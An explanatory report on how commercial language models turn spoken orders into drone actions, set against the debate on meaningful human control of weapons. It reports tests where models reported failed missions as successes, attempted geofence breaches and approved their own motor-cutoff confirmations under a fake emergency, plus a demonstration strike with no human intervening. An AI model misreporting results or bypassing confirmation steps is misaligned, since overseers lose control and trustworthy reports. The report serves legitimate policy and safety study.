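# Meaningful human control when commercial language models turn spoken orders into drone actions

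## What are drone stacks, language models and meaningful human control?

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Until recently, a person either flew it by remote control or programmed its route in advance. Armed forces and companies are now building systems that let an operator speak or type an order in ordinary language. A commercial language model, of the kind that also drafts emails and computer code, turns the order into instructions the drone can carry out. When the drone is armed, this becomes part of an older debate about how much control people must keep over weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners and many diplomats use the term "meaningful human control" in that debate.

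An operator might give order A, "hit the two trucks I marked on the map", or order B, "search the tree line north of the bridge and hit any vehicles you find". In order A the operator has already picked the targets. In order B the operator specifies only a kind of target and a place, so the machine has to find the vehicles.

### The machinery

A drone stack is all the hardware and software between an operator and a drone's action, arranged in layers that depend on one another. The interface is the screen, keyboard or microphone through which the operator gives orders and sees results. The planner turns a goal into steps, such as a route or a search pattern. The autopilot keeps the aircraft stable and steers it from point to point. Perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects and their positions. The payload is whatever the drone carries to do its job,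 such as a camera or an explosive charge.

Much of this equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A farmer can use a small camera drone to find dry patches in a wheat field, and an infantry unit can use the same drone to find soldiers in a trench. General-purpose language models are also dual-use.

A language model is a neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from billions of numerical settings adjusted in training. Developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, then train it further to follow instructions. A "general-purpose" model is one that they did not build for a single task. It can write a letter, a program or a command in a fixed format that other software accepts. The language-model layer of a drone stack writes such commands. Given order A, the model might return a command that contains two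 map positions and the instruction to strike.

The software that recognises objects in drone video does a narrower job. Developers train it on labelled pictures, and for each camera frame it returns boxes around objects, usually with a category from a fixed list and a score for how well the object matches that category. It doesn't use the operator's sentence, so its errors differ from a language model's. It may, for example, label a tractor as a truck. If a language model attaches the words "the bridge" to the wrong bridge, even a flawless recognition program will find real trucks in the wrong place. Many general-purpose models now accept images too, so one product can do both jobs, but misreading a picture and misreading a sentence remain separate errors.

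### Identify, select, engage

Diplomats usually describe an autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by its operator. Identifying means finding possible targets, selecting means choosing a specific one, and engaging means attacking it. States have disputed this definition for years because they have conflicting interests in which weapons any future rules would cover. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only systems with all three abilities, because a definition without "identify" might include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the category too narrow.

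The meaning of "select" is also unclear. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves, and gives the example of an operator who tells a system to find enemy vehicles of a certain description. The operator and the machine select the target together if choosing the category counts as part of selection, but the machine selects it alone if only the search for an actual vehicle counts.

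US policy classifies the two orders differently. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a system as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. This includes systems with terminal guidance, software that steers the weapon over the last stretch to the chosen target. Order A fits this definition, but Order B does not, because "any vehicles" is a general class of targets, which the directive does not count as a specific group. A drone that strikes whatever vehicle it finds is therefore acting as an autonomous weapon. If it shows each vehicle to the operator and waits for approval, it is semi-autonomous, even though the spoken order is the same.

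### The trouble with "the loop"

A second set of terms describes the person's role. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for approval before each attack, "on the loop" if the machine attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the machine attacks and nobody can stop it.

These phrases indicate that a person has a place in the sequence, but not what the person knows. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum to diplomats from the British campaign organisation Article 36, gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is in the loop but controls almost nothing. The labels can also blur within a single attack. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, imagines a drone that asks its operator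 to approve a strike on a moving vehicle but does not need the approval. It receives no answer and fires with one second left, while the operator is still thinking. Trabucco adds that an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 per cent chance that it is not, though the figures are equivalent.

In some weapons already in service, control depends mostly on limits set beforehand. Article 36 described one example, artillery shells known as sensor-fused weapons. A commander chooses the area shortly before launch, and the shell's sensors then search it for something that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The shell strikes the first match, which could also be a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. If the area is small and the time short, the commander can reasonably be expected to know what else is there. If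 the area is larger or the time longer, the commander knows less. Such limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks are called mission parameters. Order B roughly sets two of them, the type of target (vehicles) and the area (the tree line north of the bridge).

### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever the technology. Three of its rules matter most here.

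- Distinction: attackers may aim only at military targets. An army truck loaded with shells is a lawful target, and the school bus behind it is not.
- Proportionality: attackers must refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect. One supply truck does not justify bringing down the inhabited apartment block beside it.
- Precautions in attack: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. An operator with an hour-old picture of two trucks looks at fresh video before ordering the strike, if fresh video is available.

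All three depend on circumstances that change. A building that soldiers occupy in the morning may shelter families by evening. Proportionality also has no formula for deciding when harm becomes excessive, and lawyers and governments disagree about which harms and military advantages to count.

Order B makes the duty to verify harder to meet. An operator who has picked a particular truck can check it before launch, but when the order covers any vehicle in an area, the one the drone will hit may not have arrived yet. Sari argues that the duty applies to the object actually attacked, so nobody can fully meet it at launch. Sari reads the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body most closely associated with the laws of war, as holding that operators must finish verifying before they launch. If Sari is right, some of the checking falls either to the machine or to a person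 who stays involved during the flight. The judgement on proportionality also has to wait, because it presupposes a verified military target.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

People spoke of human control over weapons well before 2013. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" out of frustration with British policy. In 2011, the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles and satisfied the rules of engagement. In March 2013, a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control.

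Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, pointed out that the minister's promise might mean very little. Even a fully autonomous weapon has a person who sets some parameters of its mission, so "human control" in the loosest sense is always present. The organisation asked instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. First, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason a particular object was suggested, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several objects, but on this account control is no longer meaningful once a system carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh consideration.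 Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. Campaigners took it up, and many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion when government experts met in Geneva in May 2014. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives some reasons for its appeal. People without technical training can use the phrase, and it states an aim that most governments could share without having to predict what engineers will build next. Its vagueness probably helped too, since governments could endorse it before agreeing on what it required.

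That same vagueness is why the phrase has no agreed definition. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that speakers were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left open whether people must control the weapon, certain of its functions or each use of it. Some think control requires a person to make every critical decision, while others think careful design and reliable performance can be enough. A strict standard may also rule out weapons that armies have used for years without much protest. UNIDIR doubted that a precise definition was needed, because the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

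Trabucco's objection is more fundamental. She argues that existing law already requires the information Article 36 asks for, that accountability comes only after the attack, and that requiring a human action gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. She would also look for control earlier, among developers and the planners who decide where a weapon may operate. Losing speed is a military disadvantage, but someone who thinks each attack needs a human decision will knowingly accept it. Her case for looking at developers is harder to dismiss when the developer is a commercial company whose model was never designed for a particular weapon.

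The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The usual wording in the Geneva talks is now "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2025), which has long supported the phrase "meaningful human control", treats the Geneva wording as a related concept.

### The convention in Geneva

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. States adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. It has a general framework and five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers came before anyone had used them,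 which makes it a precedent for people who want early rules on autonomous weapons.

The parties to the convention took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, which began work in 2017. The forum's main appeal is its membership. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador In den Bosch, counted 128 parties to the convention, including all the major military powers.

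The drawback is the consensus rule, under which the parties adopt a decision only if none objects, so each has a veto in practice. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) traces the practice to an accident in 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that this did not bind later meetings. The parties kept the practice anyway, and governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had to negotiate those treaties elsewhere.

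The review conference of November 2026 showed how the consensus rule works. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. After a night of Russian objections, the final text committed the parties only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold advocates a treaty, but Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the diplomats failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The year before, In den Bosch had defended consensus, telling the UN that a slower agreement that everyone joined was better than a quick one that the significant military powers ignored.

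The vocabulary of this debate took shape when a commander set a weapon's limits in terms close to the ones the machine used, such as a position, a time window or a heat pattern. With a language-model layer, the operator gives an order in words and the model converts it into those values. The model may interpret "vehicles" as trucks and armoured carriers, or as anything on wheels, including ambulances. It also has to turn "north of the bridge" into an area on a map with a definite boundary. The operator who gives order B has taken a positive action, as Article 36 asked, but may never see where that boundary was drawn. This leaves open who controls the attack when a model determines what a person's words mean in machine terms.

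## How does a spoken order become a drone's action?

Operators could talk to drones before language models arrived. WS-DL's *Evolution of Language-Guided Control in UAV Systems* (2026), a post on a research blog, describes an interface from 2017 that recognised words such as "left", "circle" and "spiral". Each word stood for one of twelve pieces of flight path, and the operator had to say "yes" before the software added a piece to the route. Engineers had set the meaning of every word in advance, so an operator could ask for only those twelve pieces. A mouse with a drop-down menu was faster and more accurate than speech.

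A spoken order passes through a chain of programs, one of which is the language model. The model accepts almost any wording, so nobody can define the meaning of each phrase beforehand. Engineers instead set limits, such as which commands the model may issue and how far the drone may fly. The clearest published examples are research systems that carried no weapons, though armed forces have their own programmes.

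### From sound to a plan

The first step is speech recognition, which makes errors that matter for drones. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested a voice interface for groups of drones. The recogniser wrote "too" for "two", "read" for "red" and "Sophie" for "show feed", and a small language model then repaired the text from context. For example, the word after "drone" should be a number, so the model changes "drone tree" to "drone three". This usually helps, but if an operator says "drone, tree line north of the bridge", the order might go to drone three.

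The repaired text goes into a prompt, the written input the model responds to. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a system for simulated robot swarms in which the prompt contains an instruction about the model's role, the complete list of permitted actions and conditions, the required output format, and the user's command in English. Engineers choose everything on the list, and the model is meant to arrange the listed actions in a suitable order.

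The model also needs location data. Some systems let it query a map service, while in others ordinary software looks up the locations. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the second kind, built at Purdue University. When a pilot asked for a patrol of the forests within five kilometres of the university's airport, the model extracted the kind of place and the distance, and a map database returned the forests with their coordinates. Such a system can only send a drone to places that somebody has entered in the database, which may not include a row of trees beside a field.

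Yuan and colleagues also note that their model extracts only the kinds of information that engineers listed in the prompt, such as a starting point or a deadline. If the pilot adds "this is an urgent medicine delivery", the phrase has no effect on the route because the prompt has no category for it. A warning such as "but stay away from the farmhouse" could be ignored for the same reason.

The model outputs a structured plan in a format that other software can read. Ameri and colleagues use a plan with four fields: an action, the drone or team that should perform it, details such as a location, and a number between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence. The action must be one of thirteen, including "survey", "go to" and "land", or else "unknown". CommandSwarm produces a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions in which the next action depends on a condition. One of its test commands told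 the robots to wander until they detected a target, approach it and turn red. Order B has much the same structure, but with a strike instead of the colour change.

When an operator leaves a detail out of an order, the software has to fill it in with a default, which is a decision made by someone who never heard that order. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Real-Time UAV Control* (2025) describes a small indoor drone that takes spoken orders in English and Arabic through Google's Gemini. If the speaker says "go higher" without giving a distance, the drone climbs half a metre. In the Purdue system, an order that did not mention the number of drones produced a plan for one, until the pilot asked for five.

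A complete command can still be ambiguous. Given an Arabic command that translates as "ascend two metres forward", the voice-controlled drone's model returned two movements, two metres up and two metres forward. The speaker might equally have wanted a diagonal path two metres long. The model chose between these meanings without using a default.

### Checking the plan

Before any drone moves, most designs pass the model's plan to a conventional program that checks it against fixed rules. In CommandSwarm, the model only proposes a behaviour tree. A parser, a program that checks the structure of the text, rejects the tree if its format is wrong or if it contains an action that is not on the allowed list. The model therefore cannot make a robot perform an unlisted action, but the parser would still accept a correctly written plan for the wrong bridge.

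Physical limits are easy to check as well. The indoor drone may fly between 0.1 and 2.5 metres above the floor, at no more than half a metre per second, and with at least 20 per cent of its battery left. If a command breaks one of these limits, the safety software gives a spoken warning or rewrites the command to comply. Lowering a toy drone by a metre this way is harmless, but rewriting a target position would be much worse because the drone would then take an action that nobody had ordered.

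Ameri and colleagues use the confidence number to try to catch misunderstandings. Above one threshold the system carries out the command, below another it asks the operator to repeat it, and in between it asks for confirmation. Aborting a mission always requires confirmation. But the language model supplies the number itself, so a misunderstood command can be carried out if the model rates it highly enough. Even with clean audio, the system identified both the action and the addressee correctly in only 70 per cent of tests.

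### From plan to flight

If several drones are available, the system has to divide the work among them. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave six language models ten simulated drones and a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres to cover. In one version, the models could call a planning tool that cut the rectangle into a grid, assigned one drone to the centre of each cell and calculated how high it had to fly for its camera to see the whole cell. In the other, the models had to work out the division themselves from the geometry.

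GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, succeeded in all ten runs with the tool and in seven without it, while OpenAI's GPT 5.2 succeeded in two with the tool and ten without it. This difference probably reflects how success was defined more than how well the models planned. With the tool, every drone had to reach its place, land and switch off its motors, and GPT 5.2 often neglected the final steps. Without the tool, a run needed only a single drone to take off and land inside the rectangle, with no collisions.

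Other systems leave less of this to the model. The Purdue software used a standard route-optimisation program to split the forests into five sectors, one for each drone. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) also turns a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, partly by generating code. The operator may not notice which method divided the area, even though a language model, unlike a fixed algorithm, may divide the same area differently the next time.

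The autopilot receives positions and simple commands, never the operator's sentence. It has to react much faster than a language model can. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected commercial models to drones. The autopilot corrected the aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second, while the main models typically took 0.6 to 3 seconds per decision. If the connection fails, the autopilot follows a preset rule, such as hovering or returning to the launch point.

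Perception software is the last part of the chain, and in a conventional design it has its own fixed list of categories. If the plan contains "vehicle" but the list contains "car", "truck" and "bus", either an engineer has already specified which categories count as vehicles or the language model selects them.

### Three positions for the model

In many systems the language model is a front end, which converts one order into one plan and has no further part in the flight. Ramos Silva and Burke found that 12 of the 22 earlier systems they examined worked this way. So does the Purdue system, which Yuan and colleagues place at the bottom of a five-level scale from "parser" to "autopilot" because they consider current models too limited to plan safety-critical flights. Everything a front end contributes is written down before take-off, so a person could in principle read it.

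A model can also act as a planner that keeps making decisions during the flight. In a system built by Iannoli and colleagues, the user states an objective, and no person takes part after that. The model reads data from the drones, issues a command and checks the result, then repeats these steps until it classifies the mission as complete or impossible.

In one of their experiments, drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors in a field, and the model had to start the irrigation if the average humidity was at or below 57 per cent or the temperature at or above 30 degrees. GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each gathered all the readings in nine runs out of ten but made the right decision in only four. GPT tended to irrigate when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended to hold back. GLM 4.7 applied the same rule correctly every time. The instruction was exact, but GPT and DeepSeek made errors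 when applying it to data that the user had never seen.

The third possibility is a model on board the drone that interprets camera images as well as words. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed at Zhejiang University. It receives the instruction, the current image and eight images from the previous four seconds. It returns a position to fly to, a box around the relevant object, a written line of reasoning and two signals, "finished" and "replan". Conventional software still handles the obstacles, but the model now identifies the object and determines whether the job is done.

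To make the model fast enough for a small computer, Wu and colleagues rank the parts of each image by their similarity to the words of the instruction and eventually keep only a quarter of them. This is sensible when a drone has to find a named object in a building. But order B mentions vehicles and not people, so the software might discard the parts of the image that show someone standing next to a truck. Wu and colleagues were building a navigation system and did not test for this.

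On-board models already fly real aircraft outdoors. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a commercial DJI drone and gave it 100 tasks that involved flying to one or two landmarks. Nobody intervened after the operator entered the instruction. The model had trained only on simulated flights, and the drone succeeded in 48 of the tasks. Both of these on-board systems draw on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a general-purpose model can run on the aircraft itself as well as over an internet connection.

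The positions can overlap in one product. Researchers also use language models for many jobs. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, a 2025 study of academic work, found that about 34 per cent of projects used them to parse commands, 31 per cent to interpret images and other sensor data, and 15 per cent to plan for several drones.

### Commercial models on a standard drone connection

Ramos Silva and Burke, of the University of California, Irvine, developed the most thoroughly tested of these designs. They published the first version in January 2026 and called it "universal", a word they have since withdrawn. Their system connects two existing standards. MAVLink is the message format that ArduPilot and PX4, the two main open-source autopilots, use to receive commands and report their state. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect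 language models to outside tools. Before this, engineers usually had to write a separate connection for each combination of model and drone.

A flight starts with a request in plain English. An application sends the request to the model with descriptions of 98 tools, which include taking off, flying to a position and reading the battery level. The model outputs a tool call, which names a tool and the values to use, such as a take-off to 20 metres. A server checks the call against limits on height and speed, the state of the aircraft and a geofence, a virtual boundary on the map. If the call passes, the server sends it to the autopilot and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next tool. The model chooses the sequence, the values and when to mark the mission complete, using tools and limits that engineers have fixed.

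In a second arrangement, for longer flights, the model submits a full list of waypoints and the server loads it into the autopilot. From then on, the model can only monitor, pause, resume or abort the flight. The same software can therefore use a model as an in-flight planner or as something close to a front end.

Ramos Silva and Burke tested eleven model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI without changing the interface. On six ordinary missions, eight of the eleven completed at least 90 per cent of their attempts in the ArduPilot simulator, and seven did with PX4. Another mission was to fly to the nearest hospital. The request contained no coordinates, so the model had to get them from Google Maps, and 37 of 51 attempts succeeded. The researchers also flew three real quadcopters inside cages. Models from five companies each completed an unfamiliar task on two of the aircraft,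 succeeding in ten of twenty attempts.

The geofence, a fixed boundary enforced by the server, worked better than anything that depended on the model's judgement. In 110 simulated trials, the models received an order to fly 50 kilometres north, far outside the geofence. They declined 48 times and tried to comply 62 times, and the server blocked every attempt.

The confirmation step did less well. Dangerous commands, such as cutting the motors in flight, require a second request with a one-time code. The server sends that code to the model rather than to a person, so the model can confirm a command without human approval. When the researchers gave the models a fake emergency order to cut the motors, some models requested the code, sent it back and cut the motors of the simulated drone. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the second step needs a channel the model cannot access, which they have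 not yet built.

The models also timed actions poorly. They have no clock and can let time pass only by making another request. When ordered to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 simulated flights. Ordinary code must therefore enforce any limit on a mission's duration. The operator also cannot rely on the model's final report. The models reported 62 of 123 failed trials as successes, and in 30 of those they repeated a false message from the server.

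### A supervised design from Brussels

De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) start from the operator's side in *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*. They work at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, and the Belgian defence ministry paid for the project from its research funds. Their example commands include "observe the area north of the building", which is close to the first half of order B.

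The design deliberately limits what a spoken order can make a drone do. A language-understanding component (no particular model is named) turns the sentence into a task type, a place or time and any stated constraints. Only task types that engineers have defined beforehand, such as observation, patrol and exploration, can proceed. Software then builds the plan from templates. For example, a patrol becomes a flight to the area, a patrol pattern and a return to base. If there are several drones, simple rules divide the area into parts. Safety checks cover collisions, forbidden zones and whether the chosen drones can do the task.

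The system may show the operator its structured interpretation of the order, and it summarises the planned actions before the drones carry them out. The operator can inspect, confirm or change the task. De Cubber and Doroftei do not specify whether the drones wait for approval or go ahead unless somebody objects, and the difference would be important for an armed drone.

The paper proposes a system and gives reasons for its design, but reports no experiments. One reason is that the system's behaviour becomes harder to predict when operators may speak more freely. The proposed system gives the model fewer choices than the Irvine system does, and gives the person more chances to intervene. Of the two, only the Irvine system has been tested, and its trials did not measure whether a human operator would notice a mistake.

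### What orders A and B leave open

None of these systems has an attack command. With the thirteen actions that Ameri and colleagues use, the system would label "hit" as "unknown", and the operator would have to explain. Suppose a similar chain did accept an attack as a task type.

Order A, "hit the two trucks I marked on the map", gives the model very little to decide. It has to match the phrase to two stored positions and copy them into the plan. A simple rule can compare the plan with the map and reject it if a position is missing or has been added. But the marks record positions, and trucks move. If one truck has left and a tractor has taken its spot, the perception software has to decide whether the object there is still the one the operator meant.

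Order B, "search the tree line north of the bridge and hit any vehicles you find", requires interpretation at almost every step. There may be two bridges nearby. "North" could mean the next hundred metres or the next two kilometres. A rule can check that the resulting search area lies inside a permitted zone, but it cannot check the model's choice of tree line because there is nothing to compare it with. The same is true of the other mission parameters.

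| What is open | Order A | Order B | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Almost nothing; the map holds both positions | Which bridge, which tree line, how far north | A: the operator's marks. B: the map database and the language model |
| Target | Whether the object at the mark is still the same truck | Whether cars, tractors or ambulances count as vehicles | The perception software's categories, or an on-board model's reading of the image |
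| Number of attacks | Two targets, but no rule for a second try after a miss | No limit | A default or fixed limit; without one, the planner and the number of available drones |
| End of the mission | After both strikes, if the system can tell that they succeeded | No time or condition | A timer in ordinary code, the model's "finished" signal, or an empty battery |
| Division of work | One drone per truck, or one for both | Who searches which part | A fixed allocation rule or the language model |

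The number of attacks is harder to control when several drones share order B. A limit of one attack per drone still allows ten drones to make ten attacks. Two drones in neighbouring sectors may also find the same vehicle near the boundary. Dividing the search area solves neither problem, so the system would need a separate count of attacks by the whole group, kept by a program that all the drones can reach.

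Even unarmed drones have known difficulty ending a mission. In a simulated comparison by Liu and colleagues, one version of their model reached the target area in 68 per cent of attempts but finished successfully in only 57 per cent. In roughly one attempt in nine, it flew into the right area but failed to stop there.

If the operator tries to end the search by voice, the model has to interpret that order too. Ameri and colleagues found that their system confused "abort", which makes the drone return or land, with "suspend", which makes it hover and wait. Someone who shouts "stop what you are doing" could trigger either command. Their remedy is to put exact definitions and examples of both commands in the prompt, so an engineer decides beforehand what "stop" will mean.

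## Who is putting commercial language models into military drone systems?

At least one company that supplies armed forces has added an attack command, which the university systems did not have. In early 2026 the American start-up Scout AI showed AI models passing a strike order down to a drone that carried explosives. Around the same time, the Pentagon opened a contest for software that would let one person command a fleet by voice.

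In this section, a system is fielded if military units use it in their normal work, demonstrated if someone has run it on real vehicles in a trial, and announced if the public knows it only as a plan, bid or contract. None of the accounts below describes a fielded system, but armed forces have good reasons to keep a working system secret, so one could be in service without the public knowing.

### BAE Systems' drone controller

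Factories can usually build drones much faster than armies can train people to fly them, and the British arms company BAE Systems set out to address the resulting shortage of pilots. Its *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) describes a controller that accepts spoken or typed instructions, such as an order to search an area. Language models turn the instruction into commands, while separate recognition software classifies the objects the vehicles detect. If the software identifies a possible threat, it alerts the operator and suggests an action. The operator can confirm the suggestion, ask for more detail or give the vehicle a different task.

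The model follows changes during the mission, and a person confirms what it proposes. It is therefore an in-flight planner as well as a front end. BAE runs the models "at the edge", meaning on computers close to the vehicles rather than in a distant data centre.

The model can call only the functions that a vehicle declares to it, such as taking off, searching or hovering. It has no access to the geofence or the collision avoidance. This resembles the Irvine design and has the same gap, because the rule would let the model order a strike as soon as somebody connected a drone that declares a strike function. BAE plans to explore links with its own range of uncrewed vehicles and to extend the controller to swarms that "deliver effect", a military phrase that can include attacks.

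BAE reports live trials with several cheap, off-the-shelf air and ground vehicles, less than nine months after the first concept. The company gives no figures for how often the controller misunderstood an order. It names no model, because the design works with any of them. Its engineers have built their own tests of whether a model suits a given job. Customers would need to repeat those tests whenever they changed the model, because models can differ widely even on a simple rule, as in the irrigation experiment.

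### Scout AI's test strike

Scout AI, founded in 2024, calls its system Fury Orchestrator. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* presents the company's video of a team of drones destroying a target after simple verbal orders. One order was to destroy a blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield and send confirmation.

According to TechSpot, which drew on a February 2026 report in Wired, an off-road vehicle then drove to a waypoint, launched its drones and directed them towards an unarmed truck. The software cleared one drone to detonate its explosive charge on impact. No person intervened in real time. Each machine acted as an independent agent whose software issued its own commands to the systems that drive or fly it. In this design, several planners work during the mission, each passing a narrower order to the next.

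The order to hit the blue truck falls between orders A and B. The operator has chosen a particular truck, as in order A, but has described it instead of marking it on a map, so the software must find an object that fits the description. This is simple if there is only one truck on the test range, but if a farmer has parked another blue truck nearby, the software decides which one the operator meant.

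Scout AI claims that Fury "keeps the human at the center". In the demonstration, the human gave an order at the start and could expect a report at the end. According to NextGenDefense, the software writes a report for commanders to review after each mission. Because models sometimes report failures as successes, a commander would also want the drone's video or another independent record of the strike.

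How far Fury counts as a commercial language model depends on where its parts come from. TechSpot reports that Scout AI draws on foundation models from hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies, while New Atlas calls the software proprietary. Both descriptions can be true if Scout AI adapted another company's general-purpose model and built its own software around it.

The demonstration shows that a chain of this kind can carry out an order through to the explosion, but because Scout AI staged the mission and published the footage itself, it can't be used to estimate how often the chain would hit the wrong truck. Scout AI holds an $11 million Pentagon contract for Ox, a related system for commanding autonomous vehicles.

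### The Pentagon's $100 million contest

The largest known programme is a prize challenge for what the Pentagon calls an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Three organisations launched it on 13 January 2026: the US Navy, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings Silicon Valley companies into military work, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. The Warfare Group continues Replicator, a programme that aimed to buy thousands of expendable drones. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), Replicator missed a key delivery goal, and commanders faced the larger problem of using so many drones without assigning a person to each.

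The American military had been testing groups of robots for more than a decade, but on simple tasks. Defense One mentions one Navy trial in which about a dozen boats performed very simple manoeuvres and another with choreographed movements. The new contest called for software that could command mixed fleets of robots from different manufacturers. DIU (2026) described the software as a layer that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine actions.

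The contest offered up to $100 million in prizes. Companies had to apply by 25 January and could not join later. The contest ran in "sprints", short rounds of development and testing, and a company that failed one could not enter the next. Emil Michael, DIU's acting director, promised that companies that performed well would move immediately into follow-on contracts, so that the Pentagon could field their systems at scale.

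Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes the guidance for entrants. Selected companies had to be ready to start testing within ten days, and the stages would run in sequence over six months. The software had to understand common military commands from people without special training. One sample order was for five craft to form a diagonal line. Another was for vehicles to hold their position, save battery and wait for further orders unless a threat crossed "Line Bravo".

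The order about Line Bravo is much harder than the other. It stays in force after the operator stops speaking, perhaps for hours, and a machine has to recognise when the condition is met. The operator hasn't defined "threat" or told the vehicles what to do if a threat crosses the line. An engineer's default, a language model or a further order would have to settle both points.

An operator's later orders may not reach the drones. The guidance warned that connections would be intermittent and that the software might eventually have to run without cloud access. Entrants therefore had to give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the machines were doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose a screen still shows five drones in formation ten minutes after an enemy jammed their radio link. The operator may believe that a recall order will work when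 no drone can receive it. An accurate display would correct that belief but would not restore the connection.

Katrina Manson reports in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the contest has five phases, which begin with software alone and move on to real vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The last phrase presumably means the whole mission, which for an attack drone may end with its own destruction.

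The contest was about attack as well as reconnaissance from the start. Michael Dodd, DIU's acting deputy director, said in the launch notice that the new layer would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. He also wanted faster attacks. The launch notice does not require a person to approve each attack, so the human who understands the system could be someone who only watches it.

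### The companies that entered

Bloomberg identified several entrants in early 2026, relying mainly on anonymous sources and partly on bid documents and other records. Some companies confirmed parts of the story, so the strength of the evidence varies.

OpenAI took the narrowest role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that two defence technology companies whose bids had been selected had partnered with OpenAI. Its model would be a front end, in the sense used earlier, translating commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

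One of the two bids came from Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles and swarm software. Janes describes a British demonstration in which operators in a shipping container used that software to direct one or more swarms. A company with such software could plausibly add a language model on top and leave the flying to its existing programs.

An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the two bids included the company's "open-source technology" and promised that any use would comply with OpenAI's usage policy. If this means an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the bidders could run it without OpenAI's involvement. They could also run it without the cloud, which the contest might require.

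SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, entered with a much broader role. Manson's sources expected them to work on the entire project together, and no published boundary separates their work on translating orders from controlling drones. Neither company responded to her questions. Their owner, Elon Musk, had earlier called for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. A voice-controlled swarm could become such a weapon if nobody had to approve its targets.

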